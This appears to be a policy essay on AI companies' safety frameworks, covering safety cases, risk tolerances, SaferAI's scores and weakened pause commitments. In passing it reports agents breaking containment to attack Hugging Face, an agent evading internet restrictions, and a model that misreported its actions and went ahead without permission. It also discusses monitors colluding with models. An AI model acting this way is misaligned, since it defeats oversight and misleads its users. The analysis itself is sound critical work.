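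A reviewer also rejected alignment as a primary strategy, arguing that the worst harms so far come from alignment working "too well". The reviewer cited chatbots that went along with users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, and models that helped with cyberattacks. The disagreement is partly about words, since Shah and colleagues would call a model that helps a hacker a case of misuse, and they propose different safeguards for it. The reviewer still has a point, because a model that does what its user wants can help that user do terrible things. But this doesn't show that alignment is useless against loss of control, where the danger is an AI that acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it.

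The reviewers were also sceptical of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Such monitoring helps only to the extent that the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and one reviewer considered it untrustworthy. OpenAI uses it widely, but the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI has to measure the monitoring's reliability during training and again before deployment.

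The companies' best reply to all these objections is that no safeguard has to be perfect if there are several. OpenAI compares its approach to aerospace and nuclear power, where an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. If three safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten, and they fail independently, only one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three.

However, the safeguards may not fail independently. If half of each safeguard's misses share a cause, about one action in twenty gets past all three, fifty times as many as if the failures were independent. AI safeguards could easily share a cause of failure, because companies increasingly use AI to run them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to perform most of its security work soon, including defence against other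 models. If those models were trained in similar ways to the ones they guard against, they may have similar flaws. Nobody can estimate the failure rates from experience either, as aircraft engineers can from decades of flights, because nobody has ever contained a superintelligence.

Layered defences are still better than any single defence, and they are probably the right approach for today's models. The reviewers object mainly to relying on them for systems that can outthink their overseers. For those systems, a company would need evidence that the layers fail independently. Shah and colleagues recognise this by requiring a safety case to hold even if the monitors collude with the model.

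### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, more than three months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI published a proposal for making safety cases before it trains frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, while the debate about them for frontier AI is still young. Using them before release was not a new idea either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development.

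A safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under a typical safety framework, a company goes ahead unless a test shows that the model is dangerous. A safety case requires the company to show first that the model is safe enough, so a missing or inconclusive test counts against going ahead. This matters most for highly capable models, whose test results are hardest to trust. Extending the requirement to training matters because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that should have been contained. OpenAI says the incident showed that it can't rely on containment alone.

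By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model now has to pass one safety review before staff can use it outside research and another before the public can. OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends more heavily on containment and monitoring. This approach is closer to what the institute asks for than the earlier list of principles, because it connects the state of the science to what staff may do with a model.

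Some evidence suggests that safety concerns can now stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. He doubts that OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would be sufficient, but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully carried it out. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence that OpenAI will do so, because the model would also have been a poor product. A harder test would be whether the company holds back a model that customers want but that it can't show to be safe.

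A safety case for training also has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can study earlier models and check the new one as training proceeds, but it still has to assume that the model won't suddenly become much more capable between checks. Google DeepMind makes the same assumption about gradual progress. OpenAI also writes the safety case itself and decides whether to accept it. It says that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The Future of Life Institute had already asked the company to stop its leaders from overriding that advisory group. An independent reviewer with the power to reject the safety case would make it much more convincing.

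OpenAI has also addressed the transition to AI that improves itself without human involvement, which a passing plan would have to cover. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI says the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. That is a better principle than leaving the decision to whichever company gets there first, but OpenAI would still have to specify what evidence of safety it would accept and which democratic body could refuse permission.

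## Risk tolerance and SaferAI's scores

To judge whether a model is safe enough, someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers call the highest level of a stated harm that an organisation will accept its risk tolerance, ideally expressed as a probability over a period. In older safety-critical industries it is often a number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants any system failure that would bring down an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

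Designers work backwards from such a limit. If a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours, an aircraft that can't land without it is far too dangerous. Two systems that fail independently should both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours, which is within the limit. Without the limit, the designers couldn't know whether two systems were enough.

In nuclear power and aviation, regulators set the maximum acceptable risk and companies have to show that they stay within it. AI companies set their own limits, if they have any, so nobody controls the combined risk. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing the same catastrophe, the public faces a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the International Center for Future Generations compares AI with other high-risk sectors and concludes from developers' voluntary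 commitments that AI risk management needs to be more uniform.

### From a tolerance to thresholds

An AI company can't use a risk tolerance directly, because nobody can measure a model's annual probability of causing a catastrophe. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by SaferAI founder Siméon Campos and his colleagues, describes how to turn a tolerance into thresholds a company can measure. The company first works out how its model could lead to the harm (risk modelling), and then chooses two kinds of indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a test of laboratory skills. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that get past them. The company sets thresholds for these in pairs, so that a given level of capability requires a given level of safeguard reliability.

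This example uses invented numbers to show how the pairs follow from the tolerance. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that somebody uses its model to carry out a biological attack that would have failed without it. The company estimates that 20 groups a year will try, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if the model has no safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02 a year, or about one every fifty years. That is 200 times the tolerance, so the safeguards must cut the risk about 200-fold. If they work by stopping attempts, they must stop 199 out of every 200.

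The capability threshold comes from the same arithmetic. With 20 attempts a year, the risk stays within the tolerance without safeguards if each attempt has less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. Above that, the company needs safeguards. If its next model raises the chance to 1 in 100, the safeguards have to be ten times as strong as before. If the company can't make them that strong, it has to hold the model back or admit that it now accepts more risk, an admission it could avoid if it had no tolerance.

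The company still has to work out which test result corresponds to "a 1 in 1,000 chance", which is harder than the arithmetic. It might measure how much better amateurs do at laboratory tasks with the model's help, then estimate how much that improvement would help with a real attack. It also needs a safety margin, because a dangerous ability might appear between tests.

Anthropic has used paired thresholds without stating a risk tolerance. According to the November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it defined two capability thresholds in each area of risk, and a model that reached one of them needed stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 or ASL-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025 and that the standard proved feasible to implement. So a company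 can follow this kind of rule, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether ASL-3 safeguards are strong enough, because Anthropic hasn't stated how much risk may remain once they are in place.

Omitting a stated risk tolerance is normal for the industry. METR's list of nine elements that companies' frameworks have in common includes capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and accountability, but not a stated risk tolerance.

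### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's scores show how far companies are from managing risk this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gave Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest of the twelve companies, 8%. SaferAI revised the paper after February 2026 but still scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its current scores may differ.

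Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist of what a framework should contain. A researcher compares the framework with the checklist and gives it 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. For example, a company gets 10% if it barely acknowledges the subject and 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Two other researchers then check the scores for consistency. A company scores lower for writing that it "may consider" a measure than for promising to take it, because "may consider" doesn't commit the company to anything.

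SaferAI weights its four groups of criteria equally in the total, but weights the criteria within each group by how important it thinks they are. Setting a risk tolerance is part of the risk analysis group. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives these weights and companies' scores on SaferAI's criteria. The table compares the risk tolerance scores from that edition and SaferAI's overall scores from the same month with those in the revised paper.

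| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, revised paper | Setting a risk tolerance, July 2025 | Setting a risk tolerance, revised paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 7% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 3% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 57% | 13% |

SaferAI also gives companies a verbal rating. In July 2025 no company was rated above "weak", so the "weak" range extends to at least 35%, Anthropic's score.

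G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third in the revised paper with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. This makes G42's rank less impressive, because a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will probably cover more of them, even if the scorers don't favour it.

SaferAI compares a young industry with aviation and nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues concede that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural at this stage. But companies could already write much better frameworks using provisions that exist today. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies has adopted on each criterion.

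The paper's abstract and executive summary also give the imaginary company's score as 51%, which appears to be a mistake. The executive summary lists the best achievable score for risk analysis as 28%, but that is OpenAI's overall score in that group. Combining the best provisions of all the companies gives 39%. The average across the four groups is 51% if risk analysis is scored at 28%, and 54% if it is scored at 39%.

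Even the imaginary company's 54% is far below what SaferAI thinks a dangerous industry should have. The company would score 75% on governance, where AI companies can copy banks' use of audit committees and risk officers. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, because all the frameworks combined contain well under half of what SaferAI asks for there. It would also have no complete risk tolerance to copy, because none of the twelve frameworks contains one.

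### What companies have instead of a tolerance

A risk tolerance needs a harm and a probability, and companies usually give only the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm concretely, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say whether it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of causing such harm or only a 1 in a million chance. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its description of the outcomes it wants to prevent, which is the most detailed of any company's, but they gave no company more than 10% for expressing a tolerance as severity and probability together. They also found that no company has a documented process for choosing a tolerance, and that hardly any refer to outside advice on how to choose one.

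xAI used to be the exception. In July 2025 it got 57% for setting a tolerance, far more than any of the other four, including half marks for a tolerance expressed entirely in numbers. In August it replaced its draft framework with a final version, and in the revised paper it has 13%. The final version still describes a harm in numbers, as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but SaferAI no longer gives it credit for a probability.

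Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring. Anthropic's score for the whole risk analysis group also fell, from 26% to 21%, although the framework in the revised paper was already two months old in July 2025. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, but researchers can apply the same checklist more or less strictly.

The final version of xAI's framework does contain numerical thresholds, but they fall short of a risk tolerance. According to the Future of Life Institute's November edition, xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Outsiders can check thresholds like these, but not a promise to prevent "meaningful" help with a weapon. However, it is unclear why 1 in 20 is safe enough. In the invented example above, a filter that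 let through 1 attempt in 20 would cut the risk 20-fold, but the company needed to cut it 200-fold. The filter would do even worse against attackers who rephrased their questions and tried again.

The limit on dishonesty is odder, because a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still pass. Such a limit might make sense as an early target for a research team, but not as the threshold for an acceptable risk of losing control.

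Companies' policies cover loss of control even less well than misuse. xAI's definition of harm covers only misuse. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and writes that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". SaferAI's median score for measures against loss of control, which it calls assurance processes, was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe research they intend to do. A company can therefore do fairly well in SaferAI's ratings with a good policy on biological weapons and almost nothing on loss of control, which is the subject of the existential safety grade.

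Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. A company that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 could have to justify in court its belief that it had done so. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may create legal liability, but argue that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability. They are right, but punishing companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves also gives them a reason to promise less. The law would work better if the state also set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

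Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let each company weigh its safeguards against what its competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk. That can be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one effectively sets the risk tolerance for all of them.

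A missing tolerance doesn't explain most of the low scores, though. Under the July 2025 weights, setting a tolerance counts for slightly less than 9% of the total, so Anthropic could have gone from 7% to 100% on it and gained only about eight points overall. That may be too little weight, since so many of SaferAI's other criteria depend on the tolerance. For example, a company can't show that its thresholds are strict enough without a tolerance to compare them with. On the other hand, a tolerance does little good if the company has no plan for staying below it. xAI had by far the best tolerance in July 2025, but in the revised paper it has the worst score of all twelve companies for its safeguards, 5%.

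### The "moderate" rating of 2024

SaferAI has rated a company better than "weak" only once. In October 2024, it gave Anthropic 2.2 on the 0-to-5 scale it then used and called the company's risk management "moderate". Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI got 0 in the same round, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". Anthropic's 2.2 is 44% of the maximum, so its 35% the following July looks like a considerable drop.

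But SaferAI had changed what it counted. In 2024 it looked at everything a company had published, including research papers and the technical reports that accompany models. Since then it has looked only at frameworks, because a research paper may describe something the company did once and never repeated. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described inviting testers to search a model for harms nobody had specified in advance. The practice wasn't in Anthropic's framework, so Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether the company still followed it. They also wanted to stop large companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing more.

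The pattern of scores suggests that this change mattered a lot. The two companies whose scores fell, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have the most safety publications on the Future of Life Institute's list. Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's in 2024, according to Semafor, but lower than Meta's by July 2025. Campos explained that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. Google DeepMind responded that SaferAI had not taken all of its safety work into account, and SaferAI had indeed stopped trying to do so.

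Semafor described the two rounds as the same analysis, so its readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had become less careful. That may be partly true, because SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks. SaferAI could work out how much of the drop from 44% to 35% came from its change of method by scoring the 2024 frameworks with its current one. Until it does, the drop is poor evidence that Anthropic's risk management got worse.

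"Moderate" also overstates how much of an exception Anthropic was. SaferAI required a score above 4 out of 5 for "strong" risk management, and Anthropic scored barely half of that. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing the ratings, described every company as still far from "strong". The rating also covered how Anthropic managed risk in general, not whether it was ready for superintelligence.

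### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The Future of Life Institute's staff looked for a quantitative safety plan at each of the nine companies and found none. Such a plan would be more demanding than a risk tolerance. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

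Companies can object that these numbers don't exist yet. Nobody has records of AI-assisted pandemics, and attackers, unlike aircraft parts, adapt when something stops them. Experts in risk management also admit that the field is immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus amid rapid technological change. SaferAI itself has written on its website that "we don't currently know how to properly manage AI risks", a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. Cohere left autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework for a similar reason, arguing that studies of these risks use immature methods and often don't explain clearly how the harm would happen.

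In the invented example, the company estimated 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the safeguards might need to cut the risk anywhere from 2-fold to 20,000-fold. A company could therefore choose assumptions that let it report that it was within its tolerance, and the claim would be very hard to contradict.

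SaferAI replies that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, and that leaving this level unstated only makes it harder to discuss. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly examine it. They add that an explicit tolerance lets others see when a company lowers its standards. SaferAI doesn't require precise numbers for partial credit. A company can describe a scenario in words and state what likelihood it would accept.

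Choosing a tolerance is different from showing that a company meets it. The choice is a judgement about what risks it is right to impose on other people, and a company can make it before it has good data. The objection is much stronger against the claim to have met the tolerance. But a company that can't tell whether it needs a 2-fold or a 20,000-fold reduction has learned that it can't show its model to be within the tolerance. If it took its tolerance seriously, it would then wait or build in a much larger margin. It should also publish its assumptions, so that people who know more about bioterrorism can dispute the figure of 20 attempts.

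Loss of control is the hardest risk to quantify. A company could in principle estimate the risk of misuse by counting attempts and estimating how many would succeed. A model with a hidden goal doesn't produce a series of separate attempts to count, and if one copy has the goal, every other copy probably does too. Any probability a company gave today would be little more than its staff's opinion, so Google DeepMind's decision not to set a tolerance for misalignment is understandable, and more honest than inventing a figure. But the company is still building more capable models without being able to say how likely they are to escape its control. It could at least say how unlikely that would have to be before it went ahead.

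### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also gives percentage scores, but it covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Its evidence includes safety research and the technical reports that companies publish with their models, which SaferAI now leaves out. The effect is clearest for Meta. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, while they gave it 21%. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%.

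SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in some detail how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind often writes only that it may do something. Google DeepMind does far more safety research than Meta, and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gives it credit for that, but SaferAI doesn't. AI Lab Watch's ranking of the two seems more informative for someone who wants to know which company is better prepared for dangerous AI. SaferAI's is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what each company has committed to.

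Stein-Perlman hasn't updated AI Lab Watch since September 2025, so Meta's 5% dates from before the company added loss of control to its framework.

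## Commitments to pause, and how companies weakened them

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop developing or releasing models when its safeguards are not good enough. Google DeepMind's research agenda, OpenAI's layers of safeguards and Anthropic's bumpers all depend on work that may be incomplete when a dangerous model is ready. In that case, a pause commitment is the only part of the plan left.

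A company can halt a model's release or its development. Holding back a release keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but the company's staff can still use it and thieves can still steal it. METR gives two reasons to halt development too. Training a model further is dangerous if the company can't protect it from theft, and developers can detect and correct some problems, such as a model that pretends to share their goals, only during training.

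In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve companies' frameworks included conditions for halting release, and eight included conditions for halting development. These conditions varied widely in strength. Microsoft promised to pause both development and release until its safeguards were sufficient for the risk, while Google DeepMind only gave examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the four highest-ranked companies in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally.

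### How the wording changed

Anthropic made the best-known promise. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the original policy of September 2023 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. METR quotes the steps Anthropic would take if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough. None of these steps depended on what competitors did.

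The promise was always weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, pointed out that the company could always revise it. The policy had also always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. Karnofsky admitted that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

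Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
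- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which version 3.0 defined as fitting two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into a single year. A model that could help terrorists design a new pandemic virus would not trigger the promise to delay unless it could also speed up AI research that much. In July 2026, Anthropic added that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

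The two situations also leave out the one that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or Anthropic can't tell whether any are. For such cases, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company "would strongly consider pausing", which adds no obligation. When Anthropic (2026) first clarified the point in April, it explained that it had been free to pause under version 3.0 too.

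The new policy does make it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it without them. Anthropic must also report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

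Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to pause in two steps. Its first framework said that it "would put on hold" deployment or development if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. A later version said only that its response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 contains neither statement. It gives examples of when a dangerous model would pose an acceptable risk. These include a security condition, which a company can meet by protecting its model to the same level as other models with similar capabilities. A company with poor security could therefore meet the condition if the security of those other models was equally poor.

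Google DeepMind lists conditions for going ahead. METR still counts this as a condition for halting, while the Future of Life Institute says the company has effectively voided its commitment to pause. METR's reading is defensible, because the list implies that the company will stop if it can't meet the conditions. But the list only gives examples, so it would be hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken a promise by continuing. The company still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before an external release.

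Meta's old framework told staff to stop development if a model reached the "critical" level and they couldn't reduce the risk. They would pause while they investigated whether a catastrophe was really possible. In the April 2026 framework, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". The new definition of "critical" includes models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, so Meta plans to keep developing models even when it thinks development itself may be dangerous. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the old rule applied when staff couldn't reduce the risk.

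OpenAI has kept the clearest rule of the four. Its highest threshold, "Critical", is for capabilities that create a meaningful risk of severe harm in an unprecedented way. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without similar safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, find that the overall risk of severe harm hadn't increased, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which would be easy if that developer had almost none.

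### The case for depending on competitors

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe than continuing, because the total risk depends on every developer. Under its old policy, the company promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others did. It argues that if it paused to do so while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence what happens there. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this had not happened yet, but that it was likely enough to prepare for.

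GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, a company that declared a dangerous capability had to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare one. This is a serious problem because everyone outside the company depends on its declarations. Anthropic solved it by reducing what a declaration required the company to do, but it could instead have let an outside body decide whether a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

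A game in which two companies each choose to pause or continue shows what the first reason depends on. The payoffs are the first company's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, using invented numbers, and lower is better for both companies.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| First company pauses | 2% | 12% |
| First company continues | 6% | 10% |

If the rival pauses, the first company should pause too, because that lowers the risk from 6% to 2%. If the rival continues, the first company should also continue, because pausing would leave the frontier to a careless rival and raise the risk from 10% to 12%. With these numbers, Anthropic is right, because an unconditional promise to pause could add two percentage points of risk. A promise to pause only if the rival does would avoid that increase.

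The argument fails if the 12% should be 9%. It could easily be 9%, because a second company at the frontier could also cause a disaster, and its presence pressures the first to hurry. In that case, a company would do better to pause, even alone. Nobody has measured whether a careful company makes the frontier safer by staying there, and a company whose income depends on staying is not the best judge of that.

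Whether a company should continue also depends on how dangerous its own next model is. Staying at the frontier to do safety research makes sense if the main risk is misuse by criminals who could get similar help from a rival's model anyway. If the model might well escape its developer's control, a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to build it first. The argument for continuing is therefore weakest for the systems that existential safety planning is about.

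Even when the numbers are right, the argument can lead both companies to continue. The rival probably thinks it is the careful one, so its table is the same with the names swapped. Each then continues because the other does, and they end up at 10% although both would prefer 2%. Conditional promises can get them out of this only if each can see what the other is doing and they agree on how much evidence is enough. With the numbers in the table, the first company should pause if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will pause too. Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about all of its relevant competitors, which is a much higher bar. It could remain in the bad outcome for a long time while waiting for that evidence.

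Commercial motives make a joint pause harder to reach. Suppose the first company values staying in business as much as a five-point reduction in risk. Pausing alongside its rival is then as bad for it as a 7% risk, and continuing alone is as bad as a 6% risk, so it will continue even if the rival stops. As long as the rival keeps going, outsiders can't distinguish this company from one that sincerely wants a joint pause, because both say they would stop if others did and both continue.

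### The reviewers' reply

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also faulted developers' frameworks for not requiring a company to apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't apply similar ones. The institute concludes that this encourages a race to the bottom. It recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding".

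The game supports a better argument than the one the reviewers made. If one company binds itself to pause, its rival no longer has to guess what it will do. A rival that sees the risks the same way then faces a 2% risk if it pauses and a 6% risk if it doesn't, so it pauses too. An unconditional promise can therefore bring about a joint pause, whereas a company that makes a conditional promise has to wait for others to act. By giving up its promise, Anthropic also gave other companies less reason to keep theirs.

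This works only with a rival that cares enough about the risk. If the rival will continue whatever happens, the first company would be pausing alone, which is what Anthropic fears. The reviewers' reply is therefore stronger when the rival is OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have at least written about when they would stop, than when it is a company without any framework. Anthropic could have responded to both kinds of rival by keeping an unconditional limit for the worst cases, such as a model it had good reason to think it couldn't control, and making its other promises conditional. But there is no level of danger at which it promises to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

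As Axios observed, the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. The timing is especially awkward for Anthropic, which argues that outside bodies should hold every developer to the same standard but weakened its own standard before any such body existed.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies behaved better in 2026 than they had promised to. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, because it judged the model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. In June it released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days, citing national security. The government evidently didn't think the model's safeguards were enough.

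OpenAI's rule for Critical models faced its first real test on 7 August, when the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

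OpenAI formally designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. OpenAI had stopped some of its work when it only suspected that the model was Critical, which is more cautious than its framework requires. But it restarted its largest training run before it made the designation, so the designation itself doesn't seem to have halted anything. OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and decided when to resume.

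The next pause was broader. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that the company would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. News broke a few days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

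Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August. Its policy didn't require this, since the company wasn't claiming a significant lead. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

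These pauses are good evidence that the leading companies can stop valuable work without waiting for their competitors to agree. They also count against the most pessimistic version of Anthropic's argument, in which a company that stops alone loses its place at the frontier. OpenAI paused training in August and still released a new flagship model in early September. However, a company willing to pause for a few weeks could still refuse to pause until somebody solves a hard alignment problem, because that might take years and set the company back much further.

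The causes of these pauses were also unusually easy to act on. In most cases, something had visibly gone wrong and the company had an idea of how to fix it, such as tightening the containment around its agents or monitoring them more closely. Existential safety planning has to deal with a model that has done nothing visibly wrong but that nobody can show to be safe. No incident would force a decision, and the company would have no obvious repair to complete before resuming. OpenAI's stated condition for restarting is that it should be confident in its safeguards, which would leave the decision to the people with the most to gain from restarting. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap in the companies' proposals for a joint pause, which don't define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would judge.

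Withholding a release would also do little to reduce the danger from a model used inside the company. One of the institute's criticisms of OpenAI is that outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using a model widely for some time. OpenAI's newer safety review for internal use could make a future pause begin earlier, but the company conducts that review itself.

The pauses from August onwards didn't count towards the 2026 grades because they came after the institute's cut-off date. A reviewer grading OpenAI today could reasonably give it more credit for its willingness to stop. But reviewers are also meant to look for clear criteria for halting, and OpenAI made its most important decisions about when to stop and restart case by case. Its staff, competitors and the public still can't predict what it would do with a more dangerous model.

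## How uniformly low grades fit with wide differences between companies

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade against a fixed standard, so a company can be far ahead of its competitors and still fail. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 put it ahead of competitors that have never said when they would stop, but the pauses don't show that OpenAI could control a system more capable than its staff.

In Cumming's announcement of the winter 2025 edition, Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asks for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He says they admit the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three. A company with an annual risk of one in ten would have less than a third of the risk of a company at one in three, but its risk would still be ten million times Russell's limit.

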